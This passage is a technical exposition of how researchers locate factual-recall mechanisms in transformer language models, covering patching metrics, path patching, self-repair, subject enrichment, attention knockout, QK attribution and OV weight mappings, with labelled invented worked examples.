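Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers for measuring a patch's effect. Probabilities are too sensitive to the starting point, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Rank and accuracy don't change unless the effect crosses a threshold. The logit difference can also mislead in a denoising experiment, where the wrong answer starts with a high logit. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower that logit and look like a partial success. Checking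 the two logits separately reveals the problem.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, use the percentage change in the object's centred logit. If π(Y) is the centred logit of the object Y, the metric is

`Δπ(Y) = (π_patched(Y) / π_original(Y) − 1) × 100%`

If a patch lowers the centred logit of "Paris" from 15 to 12, the change is −20%, and the negative sign means the head's original output supported "Paris". The percentage makes prompts with different baselines easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the original centred logit is close to zero. It also doesn't show whether "Paris" lost ground to "Rome" or both fell together, so it helps to report the logit difference between them too.

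The replacement is an average over prompts with the same wording but different countries. Their definition excludes the original country from this average, but in the main experiment they averaged over all 225 test prompts (15 templates filled with 15 countries). About a fifteenth of the average therefore came from the country it was meant to remove, which would make the measured effects slightly too small.

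### Changing only the route to the logits

In ordinary patching, the new output can affect every later component. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time. For the route from a head to the logits, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the new prompt, and save the outputs of all heads in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output from the new prompt, while holding all the other heads at their outputs from the original run.
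3. Compute the logits from the resulting final vector and compare them with the original logits.

The route can also end at a later head, for instance at its query. They then save the altered query from step 2, insert it into one more run of the original prompt, and recompute everything after that query.

Path patching still recomputes the MLPs and layer normalisation in step 2, so its "direct" route is any route that doesn't pass through another attention head, even if it passes through an MLP. It therefore measures more than McGrath and colleagues' direct effect does.

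Wang and colleagues applied path patching to all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like the one about John and Mary. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply reduced the correct name's lead, and patching two others increased it. Lv and colleagues used path patching on the capital-city prompts in the same model and found that L9H8 and L10H0 gave the correct capital the most support.

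### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues then ablated the three supporting heads together, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Heads that had previously contributed little now raised the correct name's logit, and one of the two opposing heads switched to supporting it. They identified eight "backup" heads and guessed that this behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks that still work with parts missing.

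McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They resample-ablated whole attention or MLP layers at the final position, one at a time, and measured the effect on the centred logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

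Later layers made up for part of the loss in two ways. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18 for one prompt, the heads in layer 20 increased their support for the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. In layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs.

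#### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are a blunt target, so Rushing and Nanda repeated the test on single heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, the collection of text on which the model was trained, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. They define self-repair as

`self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE`

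where Δlogit is the total change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. On some tokens the logit rose after the ablation. For a few heads with large direct contributions, the size of that contribution hardly predicted the effect of removing the head. The 70% in Chinchilla is an average for middle layers on factual prompts, so using it to correct the result for an individual head would be a mistake.

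#### Why it happens

Part of self-repair comes from the fall in LayerNorm's scaling factor, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If σ is the scaling factor before the ablation and σ′ the factor after it, and no later head or MLP changes its output, Rushing and Nanda's formula is

`Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE`

If a head contributes 0.5 to a centred logit of 15 and removing it makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, although no other component has compensated for the head's removal. The rescaling also changes the other candidates' logits, which is another reason to report logit differences.

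Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at around 30%. They calculated this figure as a share of the head's direct effect, after capping extreme values, but elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair. They advise treating it as a rough indication.

Another cause is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the one that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't switch off a fixed set in advance.

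Rushing and Nanda's explanation of backup heads is more speculative. They suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that the earliest one to perform it also removes the signal that triggers it. If you ablate that head, the signal persists and a later head responds to it. This fits their finding that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small began to copy names when given the residual stream that the main heads normally receive. As anecdotal evidence against the idea, they note that induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

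More recent work suggests that some of the compensation comes from a process that operates even when nothing is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that contribution and in some cases added a vector in the same direction. The effect was absent in GPT-2, which does have backup heads, so it can't account for all compensation.

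### An invented example

In a made-up example, suppose the logit of "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt is 12.0, of which one head contributes 2.0. You replace the head's output with a vector that adds nothing to that logit, and the logit falls to 11.2. The drop is only 0.8, so later components must have supplied the other 1.2.

Say that 0.7 of this comes from a backup head, whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The remaining 0.5 comes from an MLP that had been subtracting 0.9, partly in response to the ablated head, and now subtracts 0.4. Ignoring changes in LayerNorm, three tests of the same head give three different results:

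| Test | What can respond to the ablation | Change in Italy's logit | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-effect ablation | All later heads and MLPs | −0.8 | −6.7% |
| Path patching, as Wang and colleagues do it | Later MLPs | −1.5 | −12.5% |
| Direct-path ablation | Nothing | −2.0 | −16.7% |

Each of these results is correct, but they measure different things. The head did add 2.0 in the original run, and the model would lose only 0.8 without it. The −1.5 shows that the MLP was already cancelling 0.5 of the head's contribution in the original run. The backup head contributed almost nothing until the ablation, so its 0.7 is a response to the ablation. A researcher who ran only the total-effect test might dismiss the head as minor. The direct-path test alone would not reveal that the model can largely do without the head.

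### How far can you trust a patched run?

Any replacement can produce a combination of vectors that never occurs in an ordinary run. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews recent evidence on this problem, including a finding that it is common across several kinds of intervention. Sometimes it is harmless because the unusual part of the vector doesn't affect later computation. In other cases, the patch changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which makes the head look responsible for something it doesn't do. The review also cites evidence that patching estimates include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and inserted vectors. This is a reason to use closely matched prompts, such as two that differ only in the country.

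As a precaution, researchers can check whether the inserted vector is typical for its component. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, measures how far the vector lies from the component's usual outputs, allowing for how much they vary in each direction. It flags distant vectors and treats them as a problem if the patch also changed the result by at least 10% of the original difference. A low distance can't prove that a patch is sound, because an ordinary head output may still be inconsistent with the rest of the stream.

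*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results also depend on the replacement, the metric and the reference prompts, which papers often don't state explicitly. Two studies could therefore rank the same heads differently even if neither made an error. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation and recommend either freezing LayerNorm or using path patching.

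### When to accept a subject-to-object head

No single test is enough, but together they can support a claim that a head maps subjects to objects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar combination for circuits in general, with ablation, patching, new prompts and patches of unrelated states as controls. For a single head, the procedure could be:

1. **Attention.** Check that the head attends from the final position to the subject's tokens across many prompts. Attention knockout, which blocks that link and which the next section covers, can show whether the link matters.
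2. **Written output.** Use DLA by source token to check that what the head takes from the subject raises the correct object more than other objects of the same relation. Average over prompts with different correct answers.
3. **Causal effect.** Replace the head's output with its output on a prompt about another subject, and report both the total effect and the effect through the direct path. Patch in both directions and average over many replacements.
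4. **Other subjects and relations.** An output from a Louvre prompt should raise "France" in the Colosseum run. Then keep the subject and change the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that still raise "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, so a head that passes only the earlier tests may be supplying a fact about the subject regardless of the question.
5. **Random heads.** Run the same tests on randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether their name-copying heads really copied names. These heads scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head, which is much more informative than the 95% alone.

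The random baseline matters because researchers usually start by picking the highest-scoring heads, and in a model with 144 heads, some will score well on a small set of prompts by luck. It's safer to choose candidates using one set of prompts and test them on another with different subjects and wording.

A small total effect shouldn't rule out a head that passes the other tests, since a backup head may compensate for its loss. Researchers can check this by ablating the head together with its likely backups and comparing the result with ablating an equally large group of random heads. Even this test can miss part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues' full circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of GPT-2 Small's preference for the correct name. But when they searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps as large as 87% of the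 original preference.

A head with a large total effect and no direct effect needs a different description, because some other component raises the logit of "Italy".

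## What the subject position holds and how a head comes to attend to it

How much a head must compute when it attends to "Colosseum" depends on what earlier layers have already added to the vector at that position. Some mechanism must also direct the head's attention to the building's name, and this mechanism may or may not depend on which fact the prompt is about.

### Enrichment

Geva and colleagues found that early layers add facts about the subject to the last subject token, a process they call enrichment. They first saw it with the logit lens. At layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, the lens turns the vector for Iron Man into "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, it gives words like "Jr", "era" and "Junior" at layer 25, and "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" at layer 35.

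To measure this, they defined the attributes rate. For each subject s, they retrieved 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia, kept those that contained the exact name, and removed common words and very short fragments. This left a set A_s of about 1,100 tokens. They then took the set T of the 50 tokens that score highest under the logit lens at a given layer and position:

`attributes rate = |T ∩ A_s| / |T|`

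If 20 of the 50 tokens are in A_s, the rate is 40%. For tokens drawn at random, the rate would be about 2%, since A_s contains about 1,100 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. From the middle layers on, it is much lower at the first token of the name, the token just after the name and the final position. The embeddings already contain some of these associations, but far fewer. In GPT-2 XL, the best single token in a name scores 19.3% on average, and the average of the name's embeddings scores 4.1%. The figures for GPT-J are 28.6% and 11.5%.

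The measure counts any word that Wikipedia uses near the subject, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that the vector contains 25 true facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, so part of the rise could come from the lens. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still climbs in the last few layers, where the lens works better.

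### Which layers add the facts

The added information has to come from the attention layers or the MLPs. To tell which, Geva and colleagues zeroed the output of one or the other at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while removing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Zero ablation is crude, but both kinds of layer got the same treatment, so the difference is still informative. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which a later section covers, also points to MLPs at the last subject token, though mostly in the middle layers.

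Some individual MLP neurons seem to promote words related to the subject. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one neuron in layer 4 promotes "violin", "rehearsal", "opera" and "composer". For United Launch Alliance, which launches spacecraft, a neuron in layer 1 promotes "jet", "aircraft" and "rockets". The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not measure how common such neurons are.

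The large role of the MLPs may not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several families and finds that in Qwen-based models, unlike in GPT models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLPs do. The word just after the subject also has a larger effect on the answer when the subject is a single token. The paper suggests that a single position gives the model too little room to gather facts, so it continues gathering them on the next token.

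Recall of any one fact may also need only some of the layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector must pass through before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can recall a given fact. For most facts, this set skips some layers but still includes several, and one fact may need a layer that another skips. So the 88%, which describes the effect of a block of ten layers across many facts, doesn't show that every layer in the block contributes to "Italy".

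#### Do the heads need it?

A vector may encode many related words that don't affect the answer, for example if the heads use information that was there from the start. To test this, Geva and colleagues saved the vectors at the subject's tokens from an early layer of GPT-2 XL, such as layer 5, and fed them to the attention in every later layer in place of the updated ones. They then counted extractions, the cases where an attention layer's combined output at the final position gives its highest logit to the token that the model predicts.

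Replacing the subject vectors with ones from early layers cut the extraction rate by up to half, so the heads depend on what the later layers add. Doing the same at the non-subject positions had a weaker effect, although the rate was only 0.05 with raw embeddings. With vectors from after the first layer, it was already 0.59. The words of the relation apparently need little processing after the first layer, while the subject needs many more layers.

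*Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds that recall in all the language models it covers relies on the early layers at the subject's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the final position. In LLaVA-style models, which attach an image encoder to a language model, only the later site is active when the subject comes from a picture. The paper's hypothesis is that these models recall facts poorly because they can't use the early MLPs of the underlying language model.

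### Blocking attention to the subject

An enriched subject vector can affect the answer only if attention carries its content to the final position. Geva and colleagues located this transfer with a method they call attention knockout. They prevent a position i from attending to a position j by adding −∞ to the score between them, in every head of a layer, before the softmax:

`A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij)`, with M_ij = −∞ for the blocked pair

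The attention weight on j becomes zero, and the other weights grow proportionally so that they still sum to 1. If a head has weights of 0.5 on "Colosseum", 0.3 on "country" and 0.2 on "Fact", blocking "Colosseum" leaves 0.6 on "country" and 0.4 on "Fact". Knockout therefore removes what the head took from the subject and amplifies what it takes from the other positions.

The researchers blocked the final position from attending to chosen tokens, using a sliding window of nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60% in relative terms, which would take a probability of 0.50 to 0.20. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers for these tokens came earlier. Information about the relation therefore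 reaches the final position before information about the subject.

Most of the subject's information comes from its last token. When researchers blocked all but one token of the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived if the remaining token was the last one, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was any other.

#### Two reasons to read the percentages loosely

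Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking attention to the first token of the prompt, which does a lot of damage in GPT-style models whatever that token is. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the first token belongs to the subject, so blocking the subject also blocks the first token. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, blocking the subject caused a drop of up to 40%. The effect was smaller, but the two peaks stayed at different layers and in the same order.

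Leakage is harder to correct for, because blocking the final position from attending to "Colosseum" at layer 20 doesn't remove information that moved at layer 10. Geva and colleagues block several layers at once partly for this reason. But information can still reach the final position indirectly, through a token such as "country".

Chughtai and colleagues found that heads in the Pythia models can get information about the subject indirectly, through the words that follow it. In Pythia-6.9b, head L26H6 attends only to the words "plays the sport of", yet it favours basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the player's name, the head favoured the same sports whoever the player was.

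They ran a similar test on the mixed heads of Pythia-2.8b. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first among the tokens that head L23H22 promotes when it attends to the relation. When they blocked the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, "Italy" dropped to sixteenth. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the answer fell by 167 places on average, but almost all of that average comes from one case where the answer already ranked below 22,000th. The median fall is only two places, so leakage matters a lot for some heads and hardly at all for others.

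Knockout can't cleanly separate the subject's contribution from the relation's, because the relation's tokens also carry some subject information. Blocking the subject's tokens leaves that information available, and blocking the relation's tokens removes it along with the relation information.

### How the relation could shape the query

The order of the two transfers suggests how the model might select one fact from an enriched vector. The final position already contains information about "country" by the time the heads attend to "Colosseum". Geva and colleagues propose that the final position then acts as a query about the relation, and that the heads extract the matching fact.

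In terms of the head's weights, suppose the vector at the final position is r + z, where r is what earlier layers moved there from the relation and z is everything else. If x_s is the vector at the last subject token, the attention score between the two positions is

`score = (r W_Q · x_s W_K + z W_Q · x_s W_K) / √d`

Only the first term depends on both the relation and the subject. If it is large when r represents "country" and x_s represents a landmark, the head attends to landmarks when the prompt asks for a country. Elhage and colleagues use the term "query composition" for this kind of connection, in which an earlier head's output changes a later head's query.

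In an invented example, a head divides its attention between "Colosseum", with a score of 1, and a default token, with a score of 3. The softmax gives "Colosseum" a weight of about 0.12. If the word "country" adds 3 to the score for "Colosseum", the weight rises to about 0.73. The contribution of "Colosseum" to the head's output becomes about six times as large, but its direction doesn't change.

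The query account therefore works only if the model has different heads for different kinds of fact, and the relation makes the right ones attend more strongly to the subject. One head might supply countries and attend strongly when the answer should be a country, while another does the same for building materials.

Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, attention layers extract the answer on 68.2% of prompts, but on only 31.5% when the final position can't attend to the non-subject tokens. This drop fits the account above, since without the relation the query would be wrong and the heads would extract less. However, an attention layer's output also includes contributions from heads that attend to the relation itself and raise the logits of countries in general. Blocking the relation's tokens removes those contributions too, so the rate could fall even if no head's attention to the subject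 had changed.

### Heads that attend whatever the question

A direct test is to keep the subject, change the relation and see whether the head's attention to the subject changes. Chughtai and colleagues did this for several subject heads in Pythia-2.8b, using prompts about Michael Jordan's sport, country, language and so on. The heads attended substantially to his name on all of them.

Head L22H17 is the clearest case against the query account. It attends to basketball players with very high weight regardless of which relation the prompt contains, and less strongly to other athletes. The only sport it extracts is basketball. Its attention seems to depend on the contents of the subject's vector, which enter through the key, and hardly at all on the relation.

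L17H2 behaves more as the query account predicts. It extracts facts about countries, and it attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. A few other heads varied their attention from prompt to prompt in ways the researchers couldn't interpret. They found only a handful of heads like L17H2, all concerned with countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples.

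They began the project to look for attention head superposition, in which a model would handle more kinds of fact than it has heads by using the heads in different combinations. Factual recall would be a good place to look for this if the relation controlled which heads attended to the subject. They concluded that the models didn't use the relation this way enough for the idea to work.

### Facts that depend on the year

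Newer evidence from *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives the relation a larger role. The paper studies facts that change over time. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single answer, but "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should give "Real Madrid", and the same prompt with 2020 should give "Juventus". The paper calls the year a temporal anchor. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, giving each model five completed examples before the question and keeping only facts that the model got right for at least two years with different answers.

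In these prompts the year comes before the name, so the subject's tokens can attend to the year, and attention knockout indicates that enrichment depends on it. Blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the year in early-to-middle layers hurt the prediction, as did blocking the final position from attending to it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation's tokens from attending to the year had little effect.

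Niwa and colleagues then took the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year and patched it into a run with another. In the Ronaldo example, this would move the 2010 vector into the 2020 prompt. The patch raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's answer, and hardly changed those of the subject's other answers. The year's effect is mostly specific to the person. The patched vector recovered 24% to 38% of the logit difference between the two answers, depending on the model, while an average shift for the same pair of years, computed from other subjects, recovered at most 10%.

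The year also reaches the final position directly. When the researchers transferred only what the final position takes from the year, they recovered 37% to 49% of the logit difference, but almost none when they held the MLPs at that position fixed. This route therefore depends on late MLPs to turn the year into a preference for one team over another. Both routes contribute to the answer for most questions, in proportions that vary with the relation. The route through the subject accounts for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political and other posts a person held, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

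#### Changing the relation

To find out which heads use the subject's vector, Niwa and colleagues compared two edits to the prompt. One changed the relation, for example from "played for" to "was attending", and the other changed only the year. For each head, they measured the attention weight from the final position to the last subject token. Within each layer, they divided every head's weight by the layer's total to get its share π_h, and compared the shares before and after the edit:

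`D = ½ Σ_h |π_h(before) − π_h(after)|`

D is 0 if every head keeps its share and 1 if the attention moves to entirely different heads. For example, if a layer has two heads and the edit changes their shares from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, D is 0.3. In all four models and at every layer, changing the relation moved more attention between heads than changing the year did.

The researchers then tested whether these heads affect the model's answer. They ranked heads by how much more their attention to the subject changed with the relation than with the year, and selected the top 10%, which is about 100 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They then removed only what these heads carried from the last subject token to the final position. They chose the heads using one part of the data and ran the test on another.

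| Heads whose contribution from the subject they removed | Prompts on which the top answer changed |
|---|---|
| Relation-sensitive heads | 63% (Llama), 52% (Qwen), 52% (Ministral), 67% (DeepSeek) |
| Year-sensitive heads | 2–5% |
| Random heads from the same layers with contributions of similar size | 8–12% |

### Does this revive the query account?

Chughtai and colleagues found a few heads whose attention to the subject varies with the relation and thought them unimportant. In the newer models, a sizeable group of such heads is necessary for most correct answers. The two results are compatible, since the first came from inspecting individual heads in a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the second from removing about a tenth of the heads in models two to three times as large. Chughtai and colleagues also expected larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

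But the ablation removes everything the selected heads take from the subject, including what they would take under any relation, so it shows that the heads matter but not that the change in their attention does. The selection method also favours heads that attend strongly to subjects, because a weight of 0.6 can fall much further than a weight of 0.02. Choosing random heads with similar contributions helps control for this, but the best match left in a layer may still contribute much less than the selected head.

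The comparison with the year is also a fairly weak test. Changing "played for" to "was attending" replaces the last word of the prompt, where the query comes from, while changing the year leaves that word the same. Some of the shift in attention could therefore reflect grammar or the particular word instead of the kind of fact requested. Niwa and colleagues kept the two versions equally long, which rules out a change in token positions but not these other differences.

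A more decisive experiment would transfer only the attention weights. It would save how strongly each head attends to the subject in "The Colosseum is in the city of" and impose those weights on a run of "The Colosseum is in the country of". If the relation selects facts by changing how strongly heads attend to the subject, the logit of "Rome" should rise relative to that of "Italy". If the logits hardly move, the selection must happen elsewhere, for instance in heads that attend to the relation or in late MLPs. The evidence so far supports the claim that the relation affects which heads draw on the subject, but it doesn't show that this is how the model chooses between "Italy" and "Rome".

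### Breaking an attention score into features

These experiments show that a head's attention changes but not which information in the two vectors causes the change. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for identifying that information, called QK attribution, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and people can often give it a label, such as "first name" or "adjective", by looking at the texts where it is active. The rewriting is imperfect, so each vector also has a constant part, the bias, and an error:

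`x_final = Σ_a u_a f_a + bias + error`

`x_s = Σ_b v_b g_b + bias + error`

Here f_a and g_b are the features at the two positions, and u_a and v_b are how active they are. The query and the key are linear functions of these vectors, so you can multiply out their dot product, which gives one term for every pair of features:

`score = Σ_a Σ_b u_a v_b (f_a W_Q · g_b W_K) / √d + terms with a bias or an error`

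The terms add up to the exact score. The table illustrates this with a made-up head that attends from "of" to "Colosseum".

| At the final position | "Landmark" at the subject | "Italian" at the subject | Bias at the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asks for a country" | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| "Preposition" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The score is 3.0, of which 2.2 comes from the top row, so this head attends to the subject mostly because the prompt's expected answer is a country. In a head like L22H17, you would expect most of the score to come from the bottom row, with a large term for a "basketball player" feature. The method could therefore distinguish attention that depends on the relation from attention that depends only on the subject.

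Kamath and colleagues found something close to relation-dependent attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (big). A limited set of heads performs the step from small to large, and part of their attention score comes from "opposite" features at the final position. When the researchers changed the query by suppressing these features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to give synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

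Another example suggests that the QK circuit can contain a link between a subject and an object. When the model is asked to answer yes or no to whether the color of a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the color to "banana" if the two match, and others if they don't. Color features in the query and banana features in the key drive the attention of both groups. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's color and then compares it with "yellow", as they had expected. The association between bananas and yellow affects where these heads attend, but for a head to map a subject to an object, the association must be in what the head writes or in the vector it receives.

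An attention score can also have several independent causes. In a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the heads that attend to "Sue" match "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and separately match features for the names of aunts and uncles at the two positions. Suppressing one feature may therefore leave much of the attention in place, and other heads can also compensate. In an experiment on a similar prompt, the researchers had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest.

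QK attribution explains the score at one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. A head may attend to "Colosseum" because its score there is high or because the rest of the prompt scores low, and so far researchers have to check the other positions by hand to tell which. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between tokens as well as on their features. If the autoencoder fails to capture the feature that matters, that feature's effect ends up in the unlabeled error terms. None of the paper's worked examples involves recalling a missing fact about a named person or place, so it is not yet known what the table for a real Colosseum head would contain.

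## How a head turns a subject into an object

Leaving aside the final LayerNorm, a head that attends to "Colosseum" adds this much to the logit of a token t:

`contribution to t = A · (x_s W_OV) · u_t`

Here A is the attention weight, x_s is the vector at the last subject token, and u_t is the unembedding column for t. Nothing in the formula is specific to facts, so the link between the Colosseum and Italy must be in x_s, in W_OV or partly in each.

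### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions and the head has two. W_V keeps the first two numbers of the subject's vector, and W_O puts them in the third and fourth places:

```
W_V = [1 0]     W_O = [0 0 1 0]     W_OV = [0 0 1 0]
      [0 1]           [0 0 0 1]            [0 0 0 1]
      [0 0]                                [0 0 0 0]
      [0 0]                                [0 0 0 0]
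```

The vector for "Colosseum" is (2, 1, 0, 0). The unembedding columns are (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for "Italy", (0, 0, 0.5, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 1, −0.5, 1) for "Greece". If the head's attention weight on "Colosseum" is 0.8, the calculation goes like this:

1. Multiplying the subject's vector by W_V gives (2, 1).
2. Multiplying that by W_O gives (0, 0, 2, 1).
3. The attention weight scales this to (0, 0, 1.6, 0.8), which the head adds to the final position.
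4. The dot products with the three columns are 2.0 for "Italy", 1.6 for "Rome" and 0 for "Greece".

The same head can serve other subjects. The table adds the Parthenon, with the vector (−2, 1, 0, 0) and the same attention weight.

| | Italy | Rome | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on the "Colosseum" vector | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head's contribution, Colosseum | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Logit lens on the "Parthenon" vector | 0 | 0 | 1 |
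| Head's contribution, Parthenon | −1.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

The logit lens ranks "Greece" higher for both buildings, while the head's output ranks the correct country higher for each. But the example doesn't show where the fact is stored, because the arithmetic is the same under two interpretations. If the first number in the subject's vector means "Italian rather than Greek", earlier layers had already computed the country, and the head only converted it into a form that the unembedding can decode. If the first number only identifies the building, the link to Italy is in W_OV.

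### How often attention supplies the answer

Geva and colleagues found that attention layers extracted the answer on 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 XL, while MLPs did so on 31.3%. In GPT-J the rates were 76.7% for attention and 41% for MLPs. Attention is therefore the more common source, but MLPs also produce answers.

Sometimes an MLP only repeats an answer that attention has already supplied. In GPT-2 XL, an attention layer's update put the answer first before an MLP's did in 17.4% of examples, and in another 10.2% only an MLP's update did. These seem to be shares of all queries, since together they come close to 31.3%. If so, about a fifth of the queries had no extraction event, meaning that no single layer's update put the answer first, and the model must have reached it by adding up several weaker contributions.

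When the researchers let the final position attend only to the last subject token, the attention extraction rate fell to 23.5%. The rate was 44.4% when the final position could also attend to itself. So the subject's vector and the last word of the prompt are enough for attention to produce the answer in many cases, though far from all.

Attention layers seem to do more than copy an answer that already ranks first in the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that vector at each extraction event, where by definition the answer ranks first in the attention layer's output. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5.

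A rank of about 1,000 is still in the top 2% of a vocabulary of 50,000, so the subject's vector already favoured the answer over most other tokens. The vector may also have encoded the answer more strongly in a form that the lens can't decode, as in the worked example. An attention layer in GPT-2 XL adds up the outputs of 25 heads, some of which may raise the logits of all countries, so the jump to first place isn't due to a single OV matrix.

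### Reading a mapping from the weights

If a head's weights contain the association, it should appear without running the model on a prompt, in the same table of source and output tokens that Elhage and colleagues used for one-layer models:

`M = E · W_OV · W_U`

E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The row for "France" lists how much the head would raise each token's logit if it attended to the raw embedding of "France".

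Although the table ignores what earlier layers add in larger models, Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using the embedding matrix on both sides. For each extraction event (a case where an attention layer extracted the answer), they checked whether any head had the answer among the ten highest entries in the row for one of the subject's tokens. They found such a head for 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches involved 150 different heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

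Chance explains little of this if the search covers one layer at a time. For a name with three tokens, 25 heads with ten entries per token give at most 750 tokens, or 1.5% of the vocabulary. However, a match isn't necessarily a fact about the subject. One head maps "iPod", from "iPod Classic", to "Apple", which is plausibly a stored fact. Another maps "van", from the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", as it would for anyone with "van" in their name.

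Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer on at least 10% of the queries. Geva and colleagues call them "knowledge hubs" because their largest entries include hundreds of associations across several relations. One head links "Blackhawks" to "Chicago", "Helsinki" to "Finnish" and "Auckland" to "NZ". Another links "Korean" to "Seoul" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo", but also "Vietnamese" to "Thai". The entries are more like a list of strongly associated words than a database of facts, and they don't indicate which relation connects each pair.

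A missing match in the other 60% to 70% of the events is hard to interpret. The head may not have the association, or it may need the enriched vector instead of the raw embedding.

### MAPS: searching every head for a relation

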